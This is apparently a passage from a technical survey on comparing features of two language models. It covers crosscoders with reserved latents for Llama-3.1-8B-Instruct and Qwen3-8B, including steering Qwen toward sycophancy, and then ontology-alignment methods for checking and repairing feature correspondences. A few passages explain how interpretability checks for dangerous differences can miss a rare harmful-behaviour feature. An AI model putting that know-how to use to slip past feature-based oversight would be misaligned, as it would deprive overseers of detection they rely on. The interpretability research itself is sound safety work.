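In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one of two models, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than concepts. It also produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts in a reserved place, and others matched no concept. The paper argues that this is a good trade-off for safety work, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a few extra latents.

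The paper also compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, reserving 5% of the crosscoder's 131,072 latents. It first tested whether the shared latents could translate a direction in one model into a direction in the other. Starting with a steering direction for sycophancy in Llama, it found the shared latents with the most similar Llama directions and averaged their Qwen directions, weighted by similarity. Steering with the resulting direction made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. No single latent had a similarity above 0.38 to the original direction, so the crosscoder had not learned that direction as a latent.

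The paper tested exclusivity with a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, trained without the crosscoder. It steered one model with a latent's direction and the other with the mapped version, then had a language model rate how similarly the two behaved. Less similar behaviour meant a higher exclusivity score. Latents from the reserved parts got the top score more often than the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder. Shared latents scored about the same in both designs.

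This is reasonable evidence that the reserved latents' effects don't carry over easily. It doesn't show that the other model lacks the concept, because the linear map may handle that direction badly, or the other model may split the concept across several directions. We also can't use the lengths of the directions to tell whether the concept is missing, since a reserved latent has length zero in the other model by design.

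The dedicated-feature crosscoder also made finer distinctions than the standard one. The standard crosscoder had a single broad latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, which wasn't especially exclusive to Qwen. The dedicated-feature crosscoder had several narrower latents for pro-Chinese narratives in Qwen, and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Steering with these latents changed the models' answers as expected, so they do affect behaviour. But the number of political concepts Qwen seems to have depends on how many latents the researchers reserve for it, just as it depends on dictionary size in an ordinary SAE.

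## Detecting contradictions in a set of correspondences

The entries in a record of correspondences can each look reasonable and still not all be true. Suppose one researcher records that D, model A's feature for untruths, is equivalent to L, model B's feature for lies, and another records that D is equivalent to R, model B's feature for fiction. Together, the two entries imply that L and R are equivalent. Ontology matchers look for such problems by combining both ontologies and the alignment into one set of axioms, called the combined theory, and working out what it implies.

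### Consistency, coherence and conservativity

An interpretation assigns a set of cases to every concept. A combined theory is consistent if at least one interpretation makes all its axioms true. It is coherent if, for every named concept, some such interpretation gives that concept at least one case. It is conservative if it implies no subsumption between two named concepts of the same ontology that the ontology didn't already imply by itself. If $O_1$ and $O_2$ are the ontologies, $M$ is the alignment, and ⊨ means "implies", conservativity requires that for any concepts $X$ and $Y$ of $O_1$,

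$$\text{if } O_1\cup O_2\cup M\models X\sqsubseteq Y,\ \text{ then } O_1\models X\sqsubseteq Y,$$

and the same for $O_2$.

A stricter version would forbid new statements of every kind, but no algorithm can always decide whether a theory in the ontology language OWL meets it. Prudhomme, De Colle and colleagues (2024) therefore use the version above in *A semantic approach to mapping the Provenance Ontology to Basic Formal Ontology*.

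Consistency is a weak requirement because an interpretation may leave concepts empty. If every concept is empty, all subsumptions, equivalences and disjointness axioms are true, so a theory containing only these is always consistent. It can become inconsistent only when someone adds an individual. Prudhomme and colleagues explain that placing "plan" under both "continuant" and "occurrent", which are disjoint, means there can be no plans. The contradiction appears once the data include a plan. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* describes a merge of defence ontologies that passed the consistency check even though it left 100 more concepts unable to have any cases.

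### Two small cases

In the first case, the alignment contains D ≡ L and D ≡ R, and model B has an axiom that L and R are disjoint. The inclusions D ⊑ L and D ⊑ R are enough to make D empty, because any instance of D would have to be an instance of both L and R. The reverse inclusions, L ⊑ D and R ⊑ D, then make L and R empty too.

In the second case, model A also has a feature for flattery, G, which is narrower than D. The alignment contains D ≡ L and matches G to P, model B's feature for polite untruths. Then

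$$P\equiv G\sqsubseteq D\equiv L,$$

so every polite untruth is a lie told for advantage. Model B's own axioms don't imply this. It follows only from the alignment together with model A's axiom that flattery is a kind of untruth. No concept is empty, so a coherence check doesn't find the problem.

The table shows how the results change with the axioms.

| Combined theory | Consistent | Coherent | Conservative |
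|---|---|---|---|
| D ≡ L, D ≡ R | yes | yes | no: L ≡ R is new |
| The same, with L and R disjoint | yes | no: D, L and R are empty | no |
| The same, with a passage on which D fires | no | no | no |
| G ⊑ D, D ≡ L, G ≡ P | yes | yes | no: P ⊑ L is new |
| The same, with L and P disjoint | yes | no: G and P are empty | no |

In both cases, a disjointness axiom turns a conservativity violation into incoherence. This matters because more programs exist for finding empty concepts than for finding unwanted subsumptions.

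### Finding the correspondences to blame

The most thorough method is to give the combined theory to a reasoner, a program that works out what a set of axioms implies, and have it check every concept. This can be slow: in *Logic-based assessment of the compatibility of UMLS ontology sources* (2011), Jiménez-Ruiz, Cuenca Grau and colleagues needed almost 70 hours on a powerful server to check a merge of two medical ontologies, the Foundational Model of Anatomy (FMA) and the National Cancer Institute's thesaurus (NCI).

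They therefore used two quick tests. The first looks for a concept and a broader concept in one ontology whose counterparts in the other are disjoint. In FMA, for example, a lymphokine is a protein. The alignment matches lymphokine to NCI's "therapeutic lymphokine", which is a pharmacologic substance. In NCI no pharmacologic substance is a protein, so under the alignment nothing can be a lymphokine. This test needs only the subsumptions and disjointness that each ontology implies by itself, so the reasoner never has to process the merged ontology.

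The second test looks for two concepts in one ontology that are matched to the same concept in the other. FMA has separate concepts for a joint and a set of joints, but the alignment matches both to "joint structure" in SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for medical records. The test would detect the combination of D ≡ L and D ≡ R, because L and R are both matched to D. It would miss the flattery case, where no two features are matched to the same feature.

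Solimando, Jiménez-Ruiz and Guerrini, in *Detecting and Correcting Conservativity Principle Violations in Ontology-to-Ontology Mappings* (2014), detect contradictions like the one in the flattery case by converting the theory into if-then rules. Their program assumes that something falls under a concept, then applies the rules to check for a contradiction. In the flattery case, a polite untruth (P) is flattery (G), therefore an untruth (D), and therefore a lie (L), which is a contradiction because P and L are disjoint. The program also records which correspondences it used, here G ≡ P and D ≡ L. Each check takes time at most proportional to the size of the theory.

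The method needs disjointness axioms, which many ontologies lack. Solimando and colleagues add them by assuming that two concepts are disjoint unless one is narrower than the other or they share a narrower concept. In an example from the oil industry, the program finds two correspondences that together place "exploration wellbore" under both "well" and "borehole". Without a correction, someone searching a database for wells would also get data on exploration wellbores.

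If-then rules with a single conclusion can't express everything in a complex correspondence. The inclusion L ⊑ D becomes "if L, then D", but D ⊑ L ⊔ R ⊔ P becomes "if D, then L or R or P", which has three conclusions. If G is disjoint from all three of model B's features, then G must be empty, but a program limited to single conclusions won't detect this.

Complex correspondences have caused contradictions in practice. *Matching biomedical ontologies based on formal concept analysis* checked four alignments that included such correspondences and found one incoherent. That alignment made "bronchial secretion" equivalent to "cardiovascular system", but the first is a body fluid and the second is an organ system, and those two classes are disjoint in NCI.

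To decide what to change, matchers look for minimal conflict sets, which are sets of correspondences that together cause a contradiction but don't if any one is removed. In the first small case, the set is {D ≡ L, D ≡ R}. There may be very many such sets. Santos, Faria and colleagues (2018), in *Ontology alignment repair through modularization and confidence-based heuristics*, search for all of them but check only a few concepts. If a concept falls under two disjoint concepts, and neither of those is under the other, the paths upwards must divide somewhere, so they only need to check the lowest points where paths divide. For FMA and NCI, the fragments they had to search contained only 5% of the concepts. Their method finds only clashes between subsumption and disjointness, which they say cause most of the incoherence in such alignments.

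Meilicke (2011), in *Alignment Incoherence in Ontology Matching*, develops ways to combine fast and thorough methods. In one, a quick test first finds conflicting pairs, and the full reasoner runs only after the program has resolved all known conflicts.

A few errors can produce a long list of empty concepts. Lambrix (2019), in *Completing and Debugging Ontologies*, notes that one empty concept can make others defined in terms of it empty too, and recommends identifying the concepts where the problem starts.

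### How often alignments contain contradictions

Matching programs often produce incoherent alignments. In a comparison Meilicke presented, only 4 of 16 programs produced coherent ones, and one of the four found very few correspondences. On average, making an alignment coherent required removing about 10% of the correspondences.

Correspondences can still contradict each other after expert review. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues studied the UMLS Metathesaurus, a carefully curated resource that links more than a hundred medical vocabularies. The three ontologies they tested had no empty entities on their own, but merging them in pairs produced thousands.

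| Ontologies | Correspondences | Empty entities after merging | Conflicting pairs from the disjointness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMA and NCI | 3,024 | 5,015 | 300 |
| FMA and SNOMED CT | 9,072 | 16,764 | 14,959 |
| SNOMED CT and NCI | 19,622 | 76,025 | 34,628 |

The last merge left about a fifth of all entities in the two ontologies empty. The first figure in that column is doubtful, because the paper elsewhere gives more than 15,000 empty entities for FMA and NCI, but either number is large for about 3,000 correspondences.

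Conservativity violations are common even in coherent alignments. Solimando and colleagues looked for them in the reference alignments from OAEI's 2013 campaign, all of which were coherent. They counted an equivalence as two correspondences and left out new subsumptions between concepts that were already nested or shared a narrower concept.

| Reference alignment | Correspondences | Conservativity violations |
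|---|---|---|
| Mouse and human anatomy | 3,032 | 1,321 |
| Two social science thesauri | 6,322 | 42,045 |
| FMA and NCI | 5,821 | 19,740 |
| FMA and SNOMED CT | 17,212 | 125,232 |
| SNOMED CT and NCI | 36,405 | more than 525,515 |

The last figure is a minimum because no full reasoner could process the merged ontology. Small ontologies had fewer violations. Only five of 21 pairs of conference ontologies had more than five, and the highest count was 11. The large counts overstate the number of wrong correspondences, because one wrong correspondence high in a hierarchy creates a new subsumption for every concept below it.

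Some conservativity violations may not be mistakes. If an ontology is missing a true subsumption, an alignment that implies it reveals a gap in the ontology. Lambrix reports that two anatomy ontologies used in the same evaluation series lacked at least 121 and 83 true subsumptions. A violation is therefore better treated as a reason to check the new statement than as proof of an error.

Meilicke argues that incoherence always involves an incorrect correspondence, but Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues describe an apparent counterexample. The ontologies FMA and NCI both include the visceral pleura (a membrane around the lung), the lung and the thoracic cavity, and the obvious matches between them seem right. But NCI implies that the visceral pleura is located in something that is both a lung and a thoracic cavity, while FMA treats a lung as material and the cavity as immaterial, so nothing can be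 both. The disagreement is partly about what makes a correspondence correct. The two thoracic cavity terms aren't equivalent if that means having the same logical consequences, but they are if it means referring to the same part of the body, in which case the conflict comes from the ontologies.

### Where the axioms for features would come from

The axioms for neural features may also be wrong, because researchers have to estimate them. They could treat X ⊑ Y as an axiom of a model if Y fires on nearly every input where X fires, and treat X and Y as disjoint if they almost never fire together.

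If a team measures every relation on the same passages and records it exactly, the relations cannot contradict each other. The passages are an interpretation that makes every recorded relation true, along with anything those relations imply, and every feature that fired has at least one case in them. Contradictions can therefore arise only when some relations come from another source, such as labels, similar directions, a transport plan or a different set of texts, or when the team has rounded an imperfect relation up to an exact one.

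Researchers can test an implied subsumption against passages, whereas ontology matchers often have no data to test against because many ontologies contain no individuals. If the combined theory implies P ⊑ L, researchers can count how many of P's passages are also in L. In the 10,000 passages from the running example, P fires on 100 and L fires on none of those, so the implied subsumption is false. The most likely error is D ≡ L, because only 35% of D lies in L. The researchers can find this out without any disjointness axioms.

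Researchers may still want disjointness axioms for concepts that are too rare to count, but it would be a mistake to borrow the rule that Solimando and colleagues use, which assumes that two concepts are disjoint unless something shows otherwise. That is a sensible default for two branches of a classification, such as wells and boreholes. Features are more like attributes, and a sentence can be French, polite and a question at once, so applying the rule to features would produce a huge number of false axioms.

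Disjointness is also hard to estimate from firing patterns, because most features are rare. L fires on 150 of the 10,000 passages and P on 100. If they were unrelated, they would share 1.5 passages on average and have a 22% chance of sharing none, so the fact that they share none is hardly evidence that they are disjoint. R fires on 250 passages, and if it were unrelated to L, the chance of their sharing none would be about 2%. Their lack of overlap suggests that they fire together less often than unrelated features would, but R could still fire on up to about 2% of L's cases. Two unrelated features that each fire on one passage in 1,000 would share an average of only three passages in about 3 million.

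Looking for counterexamples may work better than waiting for them. For example, L and P might both fire on flattery in a job interview, so a researcher could write a few such passages and run the model on them. If both features fire clearly on the same sentence, they aren't disjoint.

### Exceptions, thresholds and absorption

Real features have exceptions, so a useful axiom has to tolerate a few. But a reasoner treats every axiom as exact, so it can conclude that a rare feature never fires. Suppose model B has a feature N for flattery in job interviews that fires on three passages. L and P both fire on all three, and they share no others. Those three passages are 2% of L's and 3% of P's, so a team that allows 5% exceptions would record L and P as disjoint. It would also record N ⊑ L and N ⊑ P. Together, these axioms imply that N is empty, although it has fired three times. A feature for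 a rare and dangerous behaviour could be ruled out in the same way, because its few cases would look like exceptions to a rule about more common features.

The axioms also depend on activation thresholds. Suppose flattery (G) fires on 60 passages, and D fires on all of them but only weakly on 20. With a low threshold for D, G is narrower than D, but with a higher one, only 67% of G lies in D and the axiom no longer holds. Lowering the thresholds can also make disjoint features seem to overlap, because weak, meaningless activations are then counted. Researchers can repeat the estimates at several thresholds and keep only the axioms that hold at all of them.

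Disjointness and correspondences also need to be measured over the same unit, whether tokens or passages. If a passage contains a salesman's lie in one sentence and part of a fairy tale in the next, features L and R would both fire on the passage but never on the same token. Combining token-level disjointness with passage-level correspondences could therefore produce false contradictions.

Absorption is a more serious problem because more data doesn't fix it. In the first-letter test, for example, the latent for words starting with S didn't activate on "short", which had its own latent. The two latents would look disjoint in token counts, even though the concept "short" is narrower than the concept "words starting with S".

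Suppose a second dictionary has the same two latents without absorption, called S′ and short′, so that short′ ⊑ S′. Matching S to S′ and "short" to short′ is right as far as the concepts go. But the combined theory implies

$$\text{short}\equiv\text{short}'\sqsubseteq S'\equiv S,$$

and the first dictionary's false axiom makes "short" and S disjoint. Both latents for "short" are then empty. A program that looks for correspondences to blame would return the two correct ones and never question the axiom.

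Absorption can also hide real contradictions. If G has taken over D's cases of flattery in model A, D does not activate on them, so nobody will find that G ⊑ D. Without that axiom, the combined theory no longer implies that polite untruths are lies, and the check passes even though D ≡ L is still a bad match.

Researchers can estimate subsumption from probes trained on labelled examples, because these probes don't depend on how an SAE divides the cases. They can also use a hierarchical SAE like the one Muchane and colleagues built, which makes every sublatent narrower than its parent by construction. Neither method supplies reliable disjointness axioms.

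### Checking overlap shares without exact axioms

Many of these problems come from turning a share such as 95% into an exact statement. Researchers can instead keep the shares and check whether any arrangement of cases could produce them all.

Suppose one team reports that at least 70% of D lies in L, and another that at least 70% of D lies in R. D fires on 400 passages, so L and R each contain at least 280 of them. That adds up to 560, and D has only 400, so L and R must share at least 160. They can't be disjoint. In general, if L contains a share $s_L$ of D and R contains a share $s_R$, both fire on at least

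$$s_L+s_R-1$$

of D's cases. Here that is 40%, so allowing a few exceptions wouldn't make the reports compatible with disjointness. In the running example, the shares for L, R and P add up to less than 1, so the three features can all be disjoint.

For larger sets of figures, a program can consider every combination of features that might fire on a passage. With D, L, R and P there are 16 combinations, from none firing to all four. The number of passages with each combination is unknown but can't be negative, and each reported share limits these numbers. Standard linear programming software can check whether any set of numbers fits all the limits. If none does, the software can find a minimal set of figures that can't all be true, which plays the same role as a minimal conflict set. The number of combinations doubles with each added feature, reaching about a million for 20, so the test suits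 small groups of features.

The flattery case shows how sizes affect the result. Suppose G and P each fire on 100 passages and D fires on 400. At least 95% of G lies in D, at least 90% of D lies in L, and at least 90% of G lies in P. Then D contains at least 95 of G's passages. At most 40 of those lie outside L and at most 10 lie outside P, so L and P must share at least 45 passages. If a direct count finds none, at least one of the figures is wrong.

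If D instead fires on 1,000 passages, L can miss 100 of them, and these could include all of G's cases in D, so L and P could be disjoint. A reasoner that rounded the same shares up to exact relations would report a contradiction in both situations, but the figures imply one only in the first.

Sampling error can make true figures look incompatible, so researchers should use the lower ends of the confidence intervals for shares that are supposed to be high. Figures can also look incompatible because they come from different texts. L might contain 70% of D's cases in sales conversations, while R contains 70% of them in novels. Both figures could be correct even if L and R are disjoint, because D's cases are mostly lies in one collection and mostly fiction in the other. The teams would have to measure both shares on the same texts before concluding that a correspondence is wrong.

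## Repairing a contradictory set of correspondences

When a check finds a contradiction, ontology matchers usually change the alignment and leave both ontologies alone. Most repair programs delete correspondences, but some can weaken an equivalence to a one-way inclusion, which makes a big difference when one side splits a concept.

### Repair as diagnosis

In *Evaluating Mapping Repair Systems with Large Biomedical Ontologies*, Jiménez-Ruiz, Meilicke and colleagues define a repair as a set of correspondences whose removal makes the alignment coherent. Removing every correspondence always works, so the aim is to remove as few as possible. A repair is called a diagnosis if no smaller part of it would also be a repair.

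A repair has to remove at least one correspondence from every minimal conflict set, and there may be several ways to do this. Suppose correspondence $a$ conflicts separately with $b$, $c$ and $d$. Removing $a$ resolves all three conflicts, and so does removing $b$, $c$ and $d$. Both are diagnoses, but the first is smaller. If $a$ has a confidence of 0.9 and the others have 0.8 each, removing $a$ also loses less total confidence (0.9 rather than 2.4). Finding the smallest repair takes too long when there are thousands of conflicts, so programs use shortcuts.

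### ALCOMO, LogMap and AgreementMakerLight

ALCOMO is a program that only repairs alignments. According to Meilicke's *Home of the ALCOMO system*, it detects every kind of incoherence in a large part of the OWL language, and the set of correspondences it removes is always a diagnosis. This guarantee depends on slow, complete reasoning, which users can turn off. In the fast setting, ALCOMO runs a reasoner on each ontology separately and uses a few patterns to find conflicting pairs of correspondences. It then starts with an empty alignment and adds correspondences in order of confidence, skipping any that conflict with one it has already accepted. In the example above, it would accept $a$ first and then reject $b$, $c$ and $d$.

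LogMap, a matching program with a repair step, converts both ontologies to if-then rules. It splits each equivalence into two inclusions, so it can remove one direction and keep the other. It checks broad concepts first, because an empty concept makes every narrower one empty too. For each empty concept, it collects the correspondences involved and tries removing one, then two, and so on until the concept can have cases again. If several sets of the same size would work, it removes the one with the lowest total confidence. The rules don't capture everything in the ontologies, so some empty concepts can remain.

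AgreementMakerLight (AML) starts from the conflict sets that the method of Santos and colleagues finds. It repeatedly removes the correspondence that appears in the largest number of unresolved conflict sets. If several correspondences tie, it removes the one with the lowest confidence. In the example, AML would remove $a$. Unlike LogMap, AML never splits an equivalence.

Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues ran LogMap's repair step and ALCOMO's fast setting on alignments from five matching programs. The table gives averages, with each equivalence counted as two correspondences.

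| Ontologies | Correspondences | Empty concepts before repair | Repair program | Removed | Seconds | Empty concepts after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMA and NCI | 5,565 | 33,628 | ALCOMO | 129 | 330 | 14 |
| | | | LogMap | 165 | 24 | 9 |
| FMA and SNOMED CT | 15,450 | 121,897 | ALCOMO | 955 | 2,780 | 273 |
| | | | LogMap | 2,993 | 276 | 0 |
| SNOMED CT and NCI | 28,507 | at least 295,351 | ALCOMO | 1,479 | 3,030 | at least 6,952 |
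| | | | LogMap | 2,465 | 326 | at least 315 |

LogMap was about ten times as fast as ALCOMO and left fewer empty concepts, but it removed more correspondences, including 19% of those between FMA and SNOMED CT. Accuracy changed little for two of the three pairs. For FMA and SNOMED CT, the average F-measure fell from 0.666 to 0.653 with ALCOMO and to 0.632 with LogMap.

Santos and colleagues got a different ranking when they repaired the UMLS correspondences between FMA and SNOMED CT. AML kept 8,349 of 9,008 correspondences and left no empty concepts. ALCOMO kept 8,132 and left 92 empty concepts, while LogMap kept 8,096 and left 27,250. The two comparisons used different alignments. The winning program's developers ran each comparison, so neither ranking is independent.

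A few correspondences can cause most of the contradictions. Faria, Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues, in *Towards annotating potential incoherences in BioPortal mappings*, examined 1,636 correspondences between a bone disease ontology and the NCI thesaurus. At least 34,341 concepts were empty, and 84% of the correspondences took part in some conflict. After AML removed 53 correspondences, the reasoner found no empty concepts.

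### Deleting or weakening the link to lies

In the earlier case, D ≡ L and D ≡ R conflict because model B's features for lies (L) and fiction (R) are disjoint. Removing either correspondence restores coherence. If a team uses the F scores from the 10,000 passages as confidences (0.51 for D ≡ L and 0.55 for D ≡ R), both AML and the fast version of ALCOMO would delete D ≡ L. The alignment would then link model A's feature for untruths (D) to fiction but not to lies, even though D contains 93% of L and only 72% of R.

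Splitting the equivalences gives four inclusions. Of these, D ⊑ L conflicts with both D ⊑ R and R ⊑ D, and D ⊑ R also conflicts with L ⊑ D.

Removing one inclusion can't resolve all three conflicts, but removing any of three pairs can. The table compares the confidence lost by removing each pair. One column uses the equivalence's F score for both of its halves, while the other uses each inclusion's own overlap share, such as 0.35 for D ⊑ L and 0.93 for L ⊑ D.

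| What remains | What the repair removes | Confidence lost, using F | Confidence lost, using shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| D ≡ R | D ⊑ L and L ⊑ D | 1.02 | 1.28 |
| D ≡ L | D ⊑ R and R ⊑ D | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| L ⊑ D and R ⊑ D | D ⊑ L and D ⊑ R | 1.06 | 0.80 |

When the confidences are F scores, the repair that removes the least total confidence still deletes both halves of the link to lies. When they are shares, it keeps L ⊑ D and R ⊑ D, which is what we would want for a broad feature and two of its parts. Working through LogMap's procedure by hand gives the same two results. The program therefore needs a separate confidence for each direction, as well as the ability to split an equivalence.

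The weakened alignment still leaves out how much of D the parts cover. Adding D ⊑ L ⊔ R ⊔ P, which holds for 380 of D's 400 passages, would restore that information without causing a contradiction. None of the three programs would add it, since they only remove correspondences.

### Orientation search on defence ontologies

Deleting a match is especially wasteful when an expert chose it for a good reason. *Consistency Is Not Coherence*, published in August 2026, introduces a repair method called orientation search, which tries to keep each match and find the strongest safe relation for it.

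The main test used two British ontologies, the Information Exchange Standard (IES), with 511 concepts, and HQDM, with 229. Defence and security organisations use IES to share facts about people, events and places. HQDM is the data model behind the country's National Digital Twin. An expert had listed 13 close matches between the two, ten between concepts and three between properties. Treating all 13 as equivalences produced the consistent merge with 100 newly empty concepts, including "witness", "customer" and "accused". The merge also implied 218 new subsumptions within the original ontologies, for example that every investigation is a state.

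Orientation search goes through the matches twice. In the first pass, it tries making each match's IES concept narrower than the HQDM concept. A reasoner checks the complete merged theory for new empty concepts and for new subsumptions within either ontology. If there are any, the search replaces the HQDM concept with the next broader one and tries again. If it reaches the top of the hierarchy, it drops the match.

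In the second pass, the search tries to add the reverse inclusion. If the theory still passes, the match becomes an equivalence. Otherwise, the search keeps only the first direction and records the unwanted subsumptions as the reason. The whole search made about 35 calls to the reasoner and took two minutes on a laptop.

The result was 21 inclusions, with no new empty concepts and no unwanted subsumptions. Five of the concept matches and all three property matches became equivalences. Four other matches stayed one-directional because adding the reverse inclusions would have changed what IES implies.

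| IES concept | HQDM concept | Unwanted subsumptions if reversed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Individual | 104 | Every arrest is an entity |
| State | State | 109 | Every arrest is a state |
| Period of time | Period of time | 1 | Every possible world is a period of time |
| Particular period | Period of time | 5 | Every period of time is a particular period |

The first row shows a real difference between the standards. HQDM counts activities as individuals, while IES keeps events and entities apart. If every HQDM individual were an IES entity, arrests would be entities. An expert can learn from this counterexample, but deleting the match would leave no record of the disagreement.

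### Concepts that were already empty

The remaining match linked "event participant" in IES to "participant" in HQDM. The search had to replace "participant" with the broader concept "state", because "participant" is one of 39 HQDM concepts that can have no instances even without an alignment. HQDM comes from an older data format that treats relationships as things, and the disjointness axioms in its OWL version conflict with that treatment.

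Placing "event participant" under an empty concept also empties every concept below it. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* attributes all 100 new empty concepts to this match, since the repaired alignment has none. That's plausible, because witnesses and customers sound like participants in events. But the repaired alignment also drops the reverse direction of four other matches, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this match.

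The reverse match causes a less visible problem. "Every HQDM participant is an IES event participant" passes any coherence check, but only because nothing can be an HQDM participant. Counting new empty concepts doesn't distinguish this correspondence from a useful one, so researchers should check each ontology by itself before matching it to another.

### A match with the wrong target

Weakening can't fix a match to the wrong concept. The study's example is a match between IES and Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), a small general-purpose ontology. BFO separates continuants, such as a ship, from occurrents, such as a voyage, and makes the two disjoint. IES instead treats a ship as everything that occupies its place in space and time from construction to scrapping, which makes the ship an occurrent in BFO's terms.

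The obvious match for "entity" in IES is "material entity" in BFO. The table shows how many IES concepts become empty under different matches for "entity", either alone or alongside three matches that place other IES concepts among the occurrents.

| Match for IES "entity" | Alone | With the other three matches |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to "material entity" | 0 | 101 |
| Narrower than "material entity" | 0 | 100 |
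| Narrower than "history" | not tested | 0 |

"History" is BFO's concept for everything that happens to a material entity, so it is the right kind of target. Orientation search can't find "history" because the search only moves to broader concepts. From "material entity" it would go through "continuant" to "entity", BFO's top concept, where the match is safe but almost uninformative. In this case a person chose the targets, and the reasoner only checked them.

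The middle column has zeros because IES has no disjointness axioms. The bad match causes no problem until the other three matches connect IES to BFO's occurrents, so checking the correspondences one at a time would have missed it.

### Comparison with LogMap and language models

The study also ran LogMap on IES and HQDM, along with LogMapLt, a simpler version that mostly compares names. Unlike orientation search, both tools had to find the matches themselves.

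| Program | Matches | Expert's ten concept matches found | New empty concepts | Unwanted subsumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogMap | 24 | 3 | 87 | 103 |
| LogMapLt | 36 | 3 | 214 | 112 |
| Orientation search, starting from the expert's matches | 13 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Both LogMap programs matched "event" in IES to "event" in HQDM. In IES an event lasts for some time and has participants, while in HQDM it is an instantaneous boundary. The correct counterpart is HQDM's "activity".

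In a fairer test, LogMap's repair step received the expert's ten concept matches. It kept all ten and produced no new empty concepts or unwanted subsumptions, but it reduced every equivalence to one direction, from HQDM to IES. Orientation search kept 21 inclusions to LogMap's 10, but some of the 21 came from property matches, which LogMap didn't receive. For concepts alone, orientation search kept 15.

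LogMap's result also shows a weakness in orientation search. LogMap's ten inclusions pass both checks, so a search that started from HQDM instead of IES would accept all ten in its first pass. The search could then no longer prove that "event" in IES is equivalent to "activity" in HQDM. Adding the missing direction would make every arrest an activity, therefore an individual, and therefore an IES entity. So the choice of starting ontology affects which equivalences the search keeps, and passing the checks doesn't show that it has found the right equivalences.

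Two versions of the language model Qwen3-Coder-30B also tried to pick the right match in 12 questions. The ordinary version got six right, and a version fine-tuned on IES got seven. Both matched IES's "event" to HQDM's "event" and IES's "entity" to BFO's "entity". These results are weak evidence of what the strongest models of 2026 could do, because the test had few questions and the models were small.

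Language models have done better when they judge only a program's doubtful matches. In *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer true-or-false questions about LogMap's uncertain matches. The combined system, LogMapLLM, came second overall in OAEI's 2025 biomedical machine-learning track. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues report that on mouse and human anatomy, it raised precision from 0.917 to 0.964 and lowered recall only from 0.848 to 0.842. Anatomical names are probably a better guide to matches than the names of abstract concepts such as "event".

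### Does repair delete correct correspondences?

Pesquita, Faria and colleagues raised a general objection to repair in *To repair or not to repair* (2013). If two ontologies disagree, correct correspondences between them can contradict each other. Deleting one makes the theory coherent, but it removes a correct correspondence and hides the disagreement.

The BioPortal study supports much of this. Faria and colleagues checked 419 correspondences that AML had removed and 507 that LogMap had removed in both directions. Only 44% and 42% of these, respectively, were wrong, so both programs deleted more correct correspondences than incorrect ones. Some of the correct ones had conflicted with a wrong one. If those cases are included, errors in the alignment caused 71% of AML's removals and 62% of LogMap's. Incompatibilities between the ontologies caused the rest.

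In one case, the matches stored in BioPortal, an online repository of biomedical ontologies, linked two versions of FMA, and every removed match that the researchers checked had been correct. The two versions differed on whether certain body parts were classified as material or immaterial. In another case, OMIM, a catalogue of genetic disorders, placed diseases under the body parts they affect, while diseases and body parts were disjoint in the NCI thesaurus, so no coherent alignment can include both the diseases and the body parts.

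Repair also affects how researchers score matching programs. Santos and colleagues tested AML on the large medical ontologies using reference alignments that AML itself had repaired. This favours AML, because the reference leaves out correspondences that AML tends to delete.

OAEI's *UMLS-based reference alignment* (2013) combined repairs from ALCOMO and LogMap so that the reference wouldn't depend on a single program. The combined repair still left ten empty concepts between FMA and NCI, which the organisers fixed by hand. OAEI (2014) stopped deleting disputed correspondences. It put a question mark on every correspondence that ALCOMO, LogMap or AML had removed, along with those removed from the previous year's reference, and ignored them in scoring, so including one neither raised nor lowered a program's score.

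That makes the scoring fairer, but users of the alignment still have to decide which matches to trust. Faria and colleagues suggest labelling each correspondence with the ones it conflicts with. A user of OMIM and the NCI thesaurus could then keep the disease matches for one purpose and the body-part matches for another. Labelling conflicts seems better than deleting matches when a person will read the alignment, though a program that reasons over it still needs a coherent version.

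Sometimes the ontology should change instead of the correspondences. For example, relaxing the disjointness axioms in the NCI thesaurus could allow a fuller match with OMIM. In *A Unified Approach for Aligning Taxonomies and Debugging Taxonomies and Their Alignments*, Ivanova and Lambrix look for wrong and missing relations within the taxonomies as well as between them.

### Repairing an alignment between features

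A contradiction in a set of feature correspondences could mean that a correspondence is wrong, that a dictionary divides a concept badly, or that the two models really differ. Each calls for a different response. Researchers can often tell which applies by testing the disputed statements on text instead of relying on confidence scores.

Researchers should check each model's estimated axioms separately before looking at correspondences. For example, model B's own estimated axioms made its feature for flattery in job interviews empty, a defect like those in HQDM. Changing correspondences can't repair that defect, and matching a feature of model A to the supposedly empty one could spread the error.

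If the axioms are sound, a count of shared cases usually shows which direction to drop. D fires on 260 passages where L doesn't, so D ⊑ L is clearly false. L fires on only 10 passages where D doesn't, so L ⊑ D is a reasonable approximation. Researchers can store these passages with the correspondence as counterexamples, like those in the defence study. They can also look for a better target by comparing a feature with every latent in the other dictionary. Orientation search missed "history" because it was restricted to broader concepts.

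The right way to repair a contradiction caused by absorption depends on what the correspondence is for. In the earlier example, matching S to S′ and "short" to short′ caused a contradiction because S, unlike S′, doesn't fire on "short". Weakening S ≡ S′ to S ⊑ S′ removes the contradiction and correctly describes when the latents fire. But someone who wants a detector for all words starting with S still has to change the dictionary. They could retrain it with a method that reduces absorption, or define a combined unit S ⊔ short. If other latents have also absorbed words from S, the combined unit must include those latents too.

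Retraining won't remove a difference that comes from the models. If most of model B's dictionaries have separate latents for lies, fiction and polite untruths, while most of model A's have one latent for all three, forcing a one-to-one match would only hide the split. Researchers can instead keep L ⊑ D and R ⊑ D with their shares, add the inclusion of D in the union, and note that no single latent in B matches D. If they can't tell whether a conflict comes from the models or the dictionaries, marking the disputed correspondence with a question mark, as OAEI does, is more accurate than deleting it.

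A repair can also adjust the shares themselves. If two teams again report that L and R each contain 70% of D, but a direct count shows that L and R never fire together, the two shares must fall by at least 40 percentage points in total. Linear programming can find this minimum, but it can't determine whether the shares should be 50% and 50%, 70% and 30%, or any other pair that adds up to 100% without raising either share. Recounting both shares on the same passages would determine the correct pair.

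## Moving probes and steering directions between models

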